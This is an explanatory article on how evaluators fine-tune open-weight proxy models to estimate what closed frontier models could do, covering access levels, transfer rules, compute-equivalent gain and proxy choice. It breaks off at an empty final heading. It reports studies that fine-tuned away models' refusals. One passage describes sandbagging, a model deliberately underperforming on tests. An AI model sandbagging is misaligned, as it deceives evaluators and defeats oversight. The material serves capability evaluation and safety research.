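# Fine-tuning open-weight models to estimate what closed frontier models could do

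## Why evaluators fine-tune an open model in place of a closed one

Fine-tuning is further training of an AI model after its main, far more expensive training. Companies use it to turn a raw language model into a product. Evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks or advising on pathogens, use it because it often brings out performance that ordinary questioning doesn't. Training a model freely requires access to its parameters (also called weights), the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds. The developers of the strongest models keep these on their own servers. Such models are called closed, and outsiders can only send them text and get text back through a website or a programming interface. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

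An evaluator who cannot train a closed model can train an open-weight model of similar ability, see how much it improves, and infer what the closed model would do after the same training. The open-weight model is the proxy model, and the closed model is the target model.

### What a test of the model as served can miss

The evaluator's question is what the target would score if someone could train it without limits. Nobody outside the company can do that on the day of the test, but several parties might be able to later:

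- A thief who copies the weights can train them on anything, for as long as the money for computing lasts.
- The developer goes on training its own models, before release and after it.
- A customer may get deeper access than the evaluator had, for example through a fine-tuning service that opens some months after launch.

Testing the model as the company serves it may reveal little about any of these cases. The most obvious reason is that developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and many add classifiers, separate programs that block suspicious inputs or outputs. A refused or blocked answer scores zero even if the model could have answered correctly. Even without a refusal or block, the model may do badly because it has had little practice with the test's format or the tools it has to use, which a modest amount of training can fix. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI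 Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) adds that questioning can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs, so the result depends on which techniques the evaluator happens to try. The paper's main concern is a false negative, in which the evaluation misses a dangerous capability that the model has.

On a hypothetical test of 100 questions, the served model refuses 40 and gets 30 of the other 60 right, for a score of 30. A helpful-only version, which the developer has trained to be useful but not to refuse, answers all 100 with the same accuracy and scores 50. After some weeks of training on similar problems, it scores 65. A report that gives only the first score describes the product accurately but greatly understates what someone who stole the model could get from it.

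Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean any effort to get a model's best performance on a task, whether by better prompts, tools or training. A latent capability is performance that a model does not show as served to users but reaches after modest elicitation. Nobody has fixed how much elicitation counts as modest. If a few hundred worked examples make a model good at a task, it is natural to think the ability was mostly there already. If it takes billions of words of new specialist text, the training has probably added the ability. The thief has no reason to care which is true, but an evaluator does, because a claim about what a model "could do after fine-tuning" means little without the amount and kind of training.

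### Kinds of fine-tuning

Two choices define a fine-tuning run for present purposes: which parameters may change, and what the training rewards.

Full fine-tuning can change every parameter of a model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, needs much less memory because it freezes the original weights and learns a small addition to them. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are tables of numbers. Where full fine-tuning would change a matrix *W* directly, LoRA uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* is tall and thin and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, LoRA has only 131,072 numbers to learn, less than one per cent as many. But LoRA can only make changes to *W* that such a thin product can express. That is enough for many tasks, though it is less clear that it is enough for someone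 who wants the highest score the model can reach.

As to what the training rewards, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example inputs together with the outputs wanted for them. At every step of a written example the model assigns a probability to the next word or word fragment, and training minimises

loss = −Σ log *p*(next fragment | everything before it)

so that the wanted output becomes more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning needs no written answers. The model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can be a program that checks whether code runs or whether a final answer is correct, and this lets a model practise on problems for which nobody has written out a solution. A formula such as the one above, the quantity that training pushes down, is a loss function. Someone who wants to train a model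 in a way that fits neither pattern, for instance by acting on its internal signals as well as on its outputs, has to write a different one.

### What commercial services withhold

Developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the company trains a copy of the model on its own machines, and the customer can then query the copy. An evaluator could in principle use such a service, and some researchers have. But the companies withhold much of what an evaluator needs to answer the question above, and the best-known service is closing.

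OpenAI's schedule for its self-serve fine-tuning, as OpenAI sets it out, has three dates:

- Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never run fine-tuning cannot start.
- Since 2 July 2026, organisations that have not used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days cannot create new training jobs.
- From 6 January 2027, the remaining active customers will not be able to create new jobs either.

Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI will retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the "mini" versions of both on 14 January 2027, eight days after the last training jobs. In some cases a developer may be able to reserve dedicated capacity and continue past a shutdown date. The schedule applies to the self-serve platform, so it would not cover a private arrangement between OpenAI and an evaluator, but such an arrangement would depend on the company's consent.

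Even before the closure, the platform only offered fine-tuning of models well behind OpenAI's best. A customer writing in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only variants of GPT-4.1 for SFT and only o4-mini, an older reasoning model, for RL. OpenAI now recommends replacing GPT-4.1 with a model from the GPT-6 generation. Microsoft, which also hosts OpenAI's models, offers fine-tuning of a somewhat newer model. In May 2026 it announced "gated" general availability of RL fine-tuning for GPT-5, which presumably means that customers need approval. GPT-5 was no longer new by then, and OpenAI has since scheduled it for shutdown on its own platform on 11 December 2026.

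Google is the main counterexample to the idea that closed models are becoming untrainable. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give 20 November 2026 as the general availability date of SFT for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and its *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* lists Gemini 3.5 Flash for RL. These are recent models, although Flash is the lighter line of the Gemini family and Google has already moved on to Gemini 4. In the RL service, customers can combine up to 16 reward functions and use their own Python code or web service to score the attempts. They can now decide what counts as a good answer, but they still can't rewrite the loss function that turns those scores into changes in the weights.

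Evaluators also cannot change all of the weights. Google's RL service updates only a LoRA adapter, and the SFT settings in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* are the number of passes over the data, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier. Yet Google Cloud describes full fine-tuning as suited to highly complex tasks, with the potential for higher quality, and sells it for open-weight models. According to its *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, customers can change every parameter of Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen 3 32B, then export the weights and run them elsewhere. For some newer open models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8 27B, the service offers only parameter-efficient tuning, but evaluators can download the weights and rent hardware to do full fine-tuning themselves.

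The choice is even narrower on Amazon's Bedrock service. As of July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. The other text models it lists are Amazon's own Nova line and Meta's open-weight Llamas. For RL, AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3 32B. An evaluator therefore can't use Bedrock to train a current Claude model and see what it would do.

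Providers of closed models also restrict training data, which is perhaps the most awkward obstacle when evaluating dangerous capabilities. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, it announced that it would use moderation systems to screen customers' training data for unsafe content. An evaluator who wants to know how good a model can become at writing exploits needs training data full of exploits, which such a filter is designed to catch.

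*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) reviewed more than 250 publications that used open-weight models in ways that require the weights. It found that most of those that fine-tuned or examined a model could not have done the same work through a closed model's interface, because they used techniques the interface does not offer, customised the training, or used more data than the 512 MB file that OpenAI's service accepted. During training, that service showed customers little beyond the loss and the accuracy on individual tokens. A targeted search for papers that had fine-tuned closed models found only eight that did so through OpenAI's interface and none that used another developer's. The sample ends in 2024, before Google's current RL service, and covers research in general, of which evaluations of dangerous capabilities are a small and unusual part.

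Restricted fine-tuning services are still useful to evaluators. Miller and colleagues describe how researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's interface on a handful of adversarial examples and weakened its tendency to refuse. Fine-tuning on more than 50,000 harmless examples also weakened it, which the researchers had not intended. The service customers use, with its limits, is the right place to test whether they can remove a model's refusals. It is less suitable for estimating how high a score heavy training could produce, because every limit on method or data lowers the estimate by an unknown amount.

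### What outside evaluators get

Evaluators who work with a developer before release may get more access than customers do, but that access may not include fine-tuning. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested early versions of GPT-4 for the ability to acquire resources and copy itself, and found the model ineffective at this. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document published with the model, that the centre had not been able to fine-tune the model or test the final version, and that fine-tuning for the task could have led to a different result.

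Charnock and colleagues have since sorted the kinds of access an evaluator might have into levels of depth. The table lists some of these and shows separately what training each level allows.

| Depth of access | What the evaluator can do without training | What training it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Query the model, read its raw reasoning, sample versions from different points in training, use a helpful-only version, switch safety classifiers on or off | None |
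| Grey-box | See the probabilities the model gives to each word fragment, some internal signals, and the responses of the safety classifiers | Unfiltered fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| White-box | See and change the model's internal signals in full, inspect the classifiers directly | Fine-tuning with a custom loss function |

The boundary between grey-box and white-box access is a little blurred, since Charnock and colleagues elsewhere count any ability to fine-tune as part of white-box access. Their table also doesn't distinguish full fine-tuning from LoRA. An evaluator with grey-box access might therefore be free to train on any data but able to change the model only through a small adapter, and a reader could not tell this from the label alone.

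Evaluators can remove refusals without any training if they have access to a helpful-only model with the classifiers off (the black-box row). In the invented case above, that alone raised the score from 30 to 50. Fine-tuning is needed for the remaining 15 points, which come from practice or new knowledge. The size of that gain in real models has to be measured, and it probably varies a lot between tasks.

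Regulation has not settled which level of access evaluators should have. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but does not define this concretely. It refers to best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues propose matching these, in order, to their three depths of access, so that black-box access counts as current best practice and grey-box access as the state of the art. This is their own reading of the Code. If it is right, a developer could follow best practice without ever letting an outsider train anything. They suggest black-box access for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, and grey-box access only for releases with a significant jump in capabilities.

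The Code is more specific about time. Charnock and colleagues report that signatories should give evaluators at least 20 business days, or four working weeks, for most model evaluations. The outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week. Charnock and colleagues think that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. A fine-tuning study needs time for both, because evaluators have to collect the data, train the model, find out that the first run went wrong, and train it again. Five working days of access to a fine-tuning interface would be hard to use well, even without other restrictions.

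Developers are cautious about giving evaluators deeper access because it makes a model's design easier to work out, and because training a model on harmful material produces a dataset and techniques that would help an attacker if they leaked. Charnock and colleagues think that companies could manage most of these risks, for example through interfaces that let evaluators train and inspect a model while its weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer could also do the fine-tuning itself and report the result, since it has the weights, knows the model best and doesn't need a proxy. But readers of the report would then have to trust the company whose product is being tested, and they could not easily tell a half-hearted training run from an honest negative result. Direct access would give evaluators better evidence about the closed model than any proxy could, but they can use a proxy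 now, without anyone's permission.

### The substitute procedure

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) is a well-known early example of reasoning from a fine-tuned open model to models that the researchers could not test. Gopal and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 70B: one with Meta's safeguards and one fine-tuned to remove them, which they called "Spicy". Hackathon participants asked both versions openly malicious questions to try to find out how to obtain the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus. The safeguarded version mostly refused, while Spicy gave some participants nearly all the key information. Gopal and colleagues concluded that releasing the weights of future, more capable models would spread such capabilities, however well developers had safeguarded the models.

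They asked about future open releases rather than closed models, but they made the same kind of inference: they trained a model they had and drew a conclusion about one they didn't. Later work has to address two gaps. They trained the model to stop refusing, but did not try to maximize its knowledge of virology. They also argued from Llama 2 to stronger models without measuring how the effect of the same tuning changes as models improve.

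OpenAI has since trained its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, much more intensively than this to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Evaluators follow four steps when they use an open-weight model to learn about a closed one.

1. **Choose a proxy.** The evaluator looks for an open-weight model as close as possible to the target in ability on the task in question. The best open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so the match is rarely exact.
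2. **Measure it.** The evaluator runs the same test on the proxy and, through whatever access is available, on the target, with the same questions, tools and number of attempts. The difference between the two scores is the capability gap. Refusals need care here, because a target that declines half the questions will look weaker than it is, and the gap will come out too small or even reversed.
3. **Train it.** With the proxy's weights in hand, the evaluator can use full fine-tuning, any data that is legal to hold and any loss function, and can take months over it. Then the proxy sits the test again. Its score after training minus its score before, on the same test under the same conditions, is the fine-tuning gain.
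4. **Infer.** From the proxy's gain and the target's untrained score, the evaluator estimates what the target would score after the same training.

The first three steps are ordinary experimental work, and other researchers can repeat them because an open model's weights remain available after a company retires a product. In the fourth step, the estimate rests on an assumption about how two different models respond to the same training, because nobody has fine-tuned the closed model.

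## From the open model's gain to an estimate for the closed model

The proxy scores *p*₀ before fine-tuning and *p*₁ after it. The target scores *t*₀ as served and would score *t*₁ after the same fine-tuning. The evaluator knows *p*₀, *p*₁ and *t*₀ and wants to estimate *t*₁.

### Three transfer rules

Suppose fine-tuning raises the proxy's score from 40% to 60%, and the target scores 70%. The table gives three simple rules and what each predicts. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 40% correct means odds of 2 to 3 and 60% means 3 to 2. Fine-tuning has therefore multiplied the proxy's odds by 2.25.

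| Rule | Formula | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Add the same points | *t*₁ = *t*₀ + (*p*₁ − *p*₀) | 70 + 20 = 90% |
| Remove the same share of errors | 1 − *t*₁ = (1 − *t*₀) × (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) | Errors fall from 30% to 20%, so 80% |
| Multiply the odds by the same factor | *t*₁/(1 − *t*₁) = *t*₀/(1 − *t*₀) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)] ÷ [*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)] | 7/3 × 2.25 = 5.25, so 84% |

Adding the open model's gain in points to the closed model's score is right if training enables every model to answer the same number of new questions, regardless of what it knew before. That could happen if part of the test needs an unfamiliar tool that neither model can use without training. The rule fails near the top of the scale, where a 20-point gain would take a closed model from 85% to 105%.

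If we assume that training removes the same share of errors from the closed model as from the open model, the estimated score can't exceed 100%. This assumption is right if training is equally likely to correct any wrong answer. But the closed model has presumably solved the easier questions already, so the questions it still gets wrong are harder on average than the open model's, and the same training may correct a smaller share of them.

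The odds rule comes from a standard model in educational testing, in which the logarithm of a person's odds of answering a question correctly equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If training raises both models' ability by the same amount, it multiplies their odds on every question by the same factor. The rule holds only roughly for the overall score on a test whose questions vary in difficulty, and the factor is undefined if the proxy's starting score is zero.

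Which rule is most cautious depends on the scores, so an evaluator can't pick one rule and always use it. Models often start with low scores on tests of dangerous capabilities. If the proxy rises from 2% to 10% and the target scores 10%, adding points gives 18% and removing errors gives about 17%, but multiplying the odds gives about 38%.

No rule is correct in general, because average scores don't show which questions each model gets right. Suppose the target answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, and the proxy learned to answer 20 more through fine-tuning. Learning the same 20 would raise the target's score to 90% if it had been getting them all wrong, but would add nothing if it already got them all right. Evaluators have both models' answers, so they can easily count the overlap. But the target might learn different questions from the same training, and some model families gain more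 than others.

Refusals can affect the estimate more than the choice of rule does. Suppose that 12 of the proxy's 20 points came from ending its refusals, and that the evaluator measured the target's 70% on a helpful-only version. Because that version doesn't refuse, the proxy's gain should be measured from 52%, its score without refusals. Adding the remaining 8 points to the target's score gives 78%. The proxy's errors fall by a sixth, from 48% to 40%, and removing a sixth of the target's errors gives 75%. The odds rule gives about 76%. The correction lowers the three estimates by 12, 5 and 8 points respectively and leaves them within 3 points of each other. To make this correction, the evaluator also needs to measure the proxy after its refusals are gone but before any training on the task.

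### Four claims of different strength

A fine-tuned proxy might serve as evidence for any of these claims about the target:

- Some gain is possible, so the target would score higher than it does as served.
- The target would do at least as well as the tuned proxy. This sets a floor.
- The gain would have a certain size.
- No training would take the target above a certain score. This sets a ceiling.

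The claim that the closed model would gain something needs the least evidence. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed fourteen techniques that improve a finished model, including fine-tuning, prompting and tools, and found large benefits from most of them. But the human-feedback training behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, brought no gain on many language benchmarks. The closed model's developer may also have already given it the training in question.

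Estimating the size of the closed model's gain requires one of the transfer rules or something similar. Using the fine-tuned open model's performance as a floor is attractive because it needs no such rule, but it assumes that the closed model would still be ahead after the same training.

### Does the stronger model stay stronger?

In the invented example, the floor is useless because the tuned proxy reaches 60% and the untuned target already scores 70%. The floor becomes informative when the tuned proxy scores higher than the untuned target, as happened in a study of network defence.

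Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, asked language models where to place honeypots, decoys that only an intruder has reason to touch. Each model received a description of a network of 8 to 25 machines that had just lost one machine, and output a probability for each possible placement. The researchers scored each output by its exploitability gap, which is how much worse the defender does than with the optimal strategy if the attacker responds as well as possible.

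The researchers fine-tuned six open-weight models with 3.8 to 12.2 billion parameters on 1,047 solved examples and tested them on 1,524 others. They also tested Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, all closed models, without tuning them. Every closed model beat every open one before tuning, but five of the six open models beat the best closed one afterwards. The table compares Mistral-7B, the strongest tuned model, with the two best closed models, and separates the cases by whether the missing machine had been on a possible attack path.

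| Source of the answer | Gap, all cases | Machine on an attack path | Machine on no attack path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 597.61 | 532.34 | 635.53 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 216.80 | 432.96 | 91.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, untuned | 511.16 | 531.39 | 499.40 |
| GPT-5 Mini, untuned | 517.67 | 487.67 | 535.10 |
| Equal probability for every placement | 479.94 | 450.94 | 496.79 |
| Exact solver | 9.09 | 6.63 | 10.52 |

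If Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite stayed stronger than the open model after the same tuning, its gap would be 216.80 or less. That seems plausible, but nobody tuned it to check. The closed models were also their developers' cheaper versions, so this does not show a small tuned model beating a frontier one. The result is consistent with earlier work, cited in *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026), in which general-purpose models often do worse than smaller ones built for a task.

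The headline numbers somewhat overstate the tuned model's performance. Most of Mistral's advantage comes from cases where the missing machine was on no attack path. In the other cases, it is only slightly better than giving every placement equal probability. Tuning also raised its share of valid answers (properly formed probability distributions) from 12% to 72%. The closed models started at 43% to 62%, so they have less to gain from learning to write a valid answer. This is another form of the refusal problem. Sayed and colleagues also split their data by example, so a network in the test could have appeared in training with a different machine missing. However, they used LoRA, and full fine-tuning might have reduced the gap further.

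The six open models provide a small check on whether models keep their order after tuning. Of the 15 possible pairs, 12 did. But four models that had been within about 16 points of each other ended up about 139 points apart, and Gemma-3-12B, the largest of the six, finished behind three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. An estimate of the size of the closed model's gap after tuning would be even less secure. Tuning removed 19.2% of the gap for Phi-3-mini and 63.7% for Mistral. Applying those shares to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gives remaining gaps of about 413 and 186.

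Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested the assumption on many more pairs. They made 50 versions of a one-billion-parameter model by varying its pretraining, fine-tuned each one, and checked for all 1,225 pairs whether scores from before fine-tuning predicted which model would be better afterwards. Few-shot accuracy on the same type of task, measured with a few solved examples in the prompt, correctly predicted the better model in 57% of pairs for commonsense reasoning, 77% for answering questions from supplied documents and 47% for answering from memory, compared with 50% by chance. A standard measure of how well a model predicts ordinary text was right in only 33% to 38% of pairs, so choosing the model that did worse on that measure would have been right more often.

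Better predictors did about as well as chance on the fifth of pairs that ended closest together and were right about 90% of the time on the fifth that ended furthest apart. Zeng and colleagues sorted the pairs by the difference after fine-tuning, which an evaluator doesn't know in advance, so this result doesn't show that the floor is safe whenever the target has a big lead. Their models were also all the same size. A closed target has probably had far more computing power than its proxy, and studies across model sizes generally find that larger models also do better after fine-tuning. The 50 models are therefore a harder test of the assumption than most real cases would be.

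Another reason to distrust a lead measured before training is that the leading model may be more familiar with the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models rank differently on GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests, when researchers test them directly. The two rankings agree much better after each model has had the same kind of training for the test, so some of the original differences seem to reflect familiarity with a particular test. If a target leads its proxy because of that familiarity, equal training could remove the lead.

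The floor is most believable when the target leads by a wide margin on several related tests. This is in tension with the usual advice to choose a proxy as close to the target as possible. With a close match, the evaluator has to extrapolate less when estimating the size of the gain, but the two models' ranking is more likely to reverse.

### Why a proxy gives no ceiling

A developer who wants to argue that a model is safe even if someone steals and retrains it needs an upper bound on how capable retraining could make it. The tuned proxy's score is the best result among the training methods the evaluator tried. Someone else may later find a better method, so the score isn't an upper bound even for the proxy. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues recommend treating any measured dangerous capability as a lower bound.

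The target might also gain more than the proxy, and the proxy's two scores can't rule this out. Larger models often benefit more from the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed. Asking a model to reason step by step helps large models more than small ones. Toolformer was fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, and its small versions struggled to learn this.

Fine-tuning can miss some of a model's ability even when the evaluator can train the target model itself. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives three conditions that must hold before fine-tuning can put an upper bound on that ability. Any underperformance on the test must also appear on the training tasks, training must penalise it, and the penalty must be enough to remove it.

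Each of these conditions can fail for ordinary reasons. Human demonstrations may teach a model a strategy that isn't the best one for it. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts, and copying the humans might make the agents worse. Human graders may not recognise a good answer they couldn't have produced. SFT may need more examples than anyone has.

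A more unusual reason is sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test. If an evaluator has only ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model might sandbag on just one of the other five, and the training wouldn't correct it. A proxy is little help, because training sandbagging out of one model doesn't reveal whether another is doing it. If the target is sandbagging, *t*₀ is too low, and so is every estimate that starts from it.

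Redwood Research describes a ceiling that holds only for some attackers. A test team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than the lone terrorists it stands in for, so if the team fails at something, the terrorists would probably fail too. But no team can stand in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose methods keep improving. An evaluator who uses a proxy also has to assume that the target would gain no more than the proxy did, on some scale, and only evidence from other models can support that assumption.

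Developers can rerun their tests as methods improve, and restrict access if a model becomes dangerous. This works only while the weights are secure, because restricting access doesn't help once they have been stolen. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start at a lower level of capability than the dangerous one. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and a threshold as met if it passed half the tasks. The open model's gain is a sensible starting point for the size of the buffer, though the right size may well be larger.

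### Compute-equivalent gain

A gain of 20 points may be huge on one test and trivial on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert gains into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. They do this in four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute *C*, without the improvement.
2. Measure its score with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model without the improvement would need to reach that higher score.
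4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, is *C*′/*C*.

A CEG of 5 means the improvement raises the score on that test as much as five times the training compute would. To apply the proxy's gain to the target, an evaluator would find the CEG of fine-tuning the proxy, then estimate the target's score if its developer had trained it with that many times more compute.

Each of the three transfer rules follows from one possible shape of the curve relating scores to compute, so choosing a rule amounts to guessing that shape. Let *g* be the CEG, and suppose that the same curve with the same slope describes both models. If every tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed number of points, multiplying compute by *g* also adds a fixed number of points. If errors fall as a power of compute, multiplying compute by *g* removes a fixed share of them. If the log of the odds rises linearly with the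 log of compute, which gives an S-shaped curve, multiplying compute by *g* multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

CEG has an advantage when the slopes differ. Suppose tenfold compute adds 15 points for models like the proxy. A 20-point gain then corresponds to a CEG of 10^(20/15), or about 22. If the target's family is levelling off near 70%, and tenfold compute adds only 5 points there, 22 times the compute adds about 7 points, so the estimate is about 77%. But the evaluator needs to know the slope for the target's family, and companies rarely publish the training compute of their closed models.

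Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had a CEG above 5 and some were above 20, while the fine-tuning they required typically cost less than 1% of the original training. They worked from other researchers' published results, so many of their figures are only lower bounds. The figures depend heavily on the test. Google researchers fine-tuned PaLM, a general language model, on carefully cleaned mathematical and scientific text. The tuned version with 8 billion parameters beat the untuned one with 540 billion on two hard benchmarks, which implies a CEG above 67, but on two easier benchmarks the estimate is about 5. A very high CEG can also mean that extra compute barely improves scores on a test, and if no untuned model can do the task, the CEG is meaningless.

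Researchers have since applied CEG mostly to improvements in how developers build models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated a CEG of between 3 and 46 for the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured CEGs directly by training a scaled-down GPT-2 with and without various innovations. Epoch AI distinguishes innovations that help at every scale from those whose benefit depends on how much compute the developer uses.

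The application of CEG closest to fine-tuning is Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, which looks at the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length before it answers. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, OpenAI's o1 improved on GPT-4o by about as much as nine times the compute would have. Across the models and tests in the analysis, the central estimate is about 10 times the compute, with a range from 1 to 100. Part of the gain comes from thinking longer when answering, about half for Anthropic's Claude models. On roughly a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined, reasoning models were essentially no better. Epoch AI could not make estimates for Qwen or DeepSeek because there were too few data points to fit a curve. This makes it harder to use CEG with a proxy, since both are major families of open-weight models.

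In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that some gains grow with scale, so they replaced the single number with a function of compute. Compared with the LSTM, an older type of network, the transformer was worth a factor of 7.9 at one level of prediction error and 29 at a lower one. Most other changes had about the same value at every scale they tested. One set of changes gave a combined gain of a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 expected from multiplying their separate gains. An evaluator who measures the benefits of better data, tools and RL separately on a proxy therefore shouldn't expect the combined benefit to equal the product of all three.

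These experiments involved pretraining very small models, with at most 29 million parameters, so they don't establish how fine-tuning behaves. If fine-tuning's value grows with scale, as the transformer's did, a CEG measured on the proxy will be too low for a target trained with more compute. Davidson and colleagues had already noted that a CEG may rise or fall with model size, and they declined to extrapolate theirs to larger models.

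## Choosing the open model and measuring how far behind it is

To use the transfer rules or the compute-equivalent gain, an evaluator must already have picked a proxy and know how far it is from the target. The usual advice is to pick a "comparable" model, but "comparable" can mean several things, and different meanings often lead to different choices.

### What "comparable" can mean

An evaluator might look for an open-weight model that:

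- gets the same score as the target on the kind of task in question
- gets the same score on a general index of ability
- came out at about the same time
- has a similar size, or took a similar amount of compute to train
- comes from the same developer

Each of these ways of comparing models has an advantage. Matching models by their scores on the task requires the least extrapolation. A general index combines many tests, so overtraining on one of them distorts the result less. Release dates are easy to find and give some indication of training methods, which change quickly. Size matters because larger models often gain more from added techniques. Two models from one developer probably share data and methods that outsiders can't see.

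Suppose the target is OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025. It scores 150.0 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Its training took an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, a figure that Epoch AI marks as speculative. The table shows an open-weight model for each of four criteria.

| Criterion | Open-weight model | Release date | ECI | Training compute |
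|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same developer | gpt-oss-120b | 5 August 2025 | 140.8 | 4.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Similar release date | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July 2025 | 145.8 | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Equal index score | GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 149.9 | No estimate |
| Similar training compute | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 128.1 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

The Llama score comes from an edition of the index seven months older than the one used for the other rows. The two editions differ by a few points for some models, but both put GPT-5 at 150. The four candidates span about 22 points and almost two years. Matching on one criterion can also worsen the match on another. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, comes within 2 points of GPT-5 with less than a tenth of the estimated compute. If the benefit of fine-tuning grows with compute, matching the models on score won't correct for this difference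 in compute.

The remaining criterion, equal scores on the task itself, can match an open model to a different closed model than a general index does. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, is an example. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), its overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, but its ability in cyber tasks is similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On a software engineering test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did much worse than Opus 4.6. It is therefore a reasonable proxy for Opus 4.6 in a study of hacking, but a poor one in a study of software engineering.

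The first proxy should probably be an open model whose score on the task is close to the target's, because the transfer rules use only the two models' scores on that task. Other criteria, such as coming from the target's developer, are more useful for choosing a second proxy. If both proxies gain about the same from training, the choice between them doesn't matter much, while a large difference shows roughly how uncertain the estimate is.

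A new leading open-weight model isn't always worth switching to. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. The Kimi K2 models also have about a trillion parameters, which makes full fine-tuning expensive.

### The leading models in late 2026

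Moonshot AI has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the French company Mistral has released the weights of Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra on a financial research benchmark. One benchmark win is weak evidence that Kimi and Mistral match the frontier. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

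Counting back 93 days leads to the start of September, but the leading closed models are newer. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November), Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November), GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November) and Gemini 4 Neon (18 November). By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore matches the closed models of late summer but is behind all four of these.

The order differs by domain. *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, lists GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model on a cyber version of Epoch's index in October 2026. GLM-5.3 matched the scores that the best closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. On a test of visual and spatial reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture assembly, the lag was about 7 months.

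Researchers measuring the gap also have to choose which version of the closed model to test. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 to everyone. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with fewer cyber and biology safeguards, and Anthropic offers it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. For a study of hacking, Mythos 5.2 gives a better starting score for the closed model because fewer safeguards interfere.

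### Epoch AI's average gap

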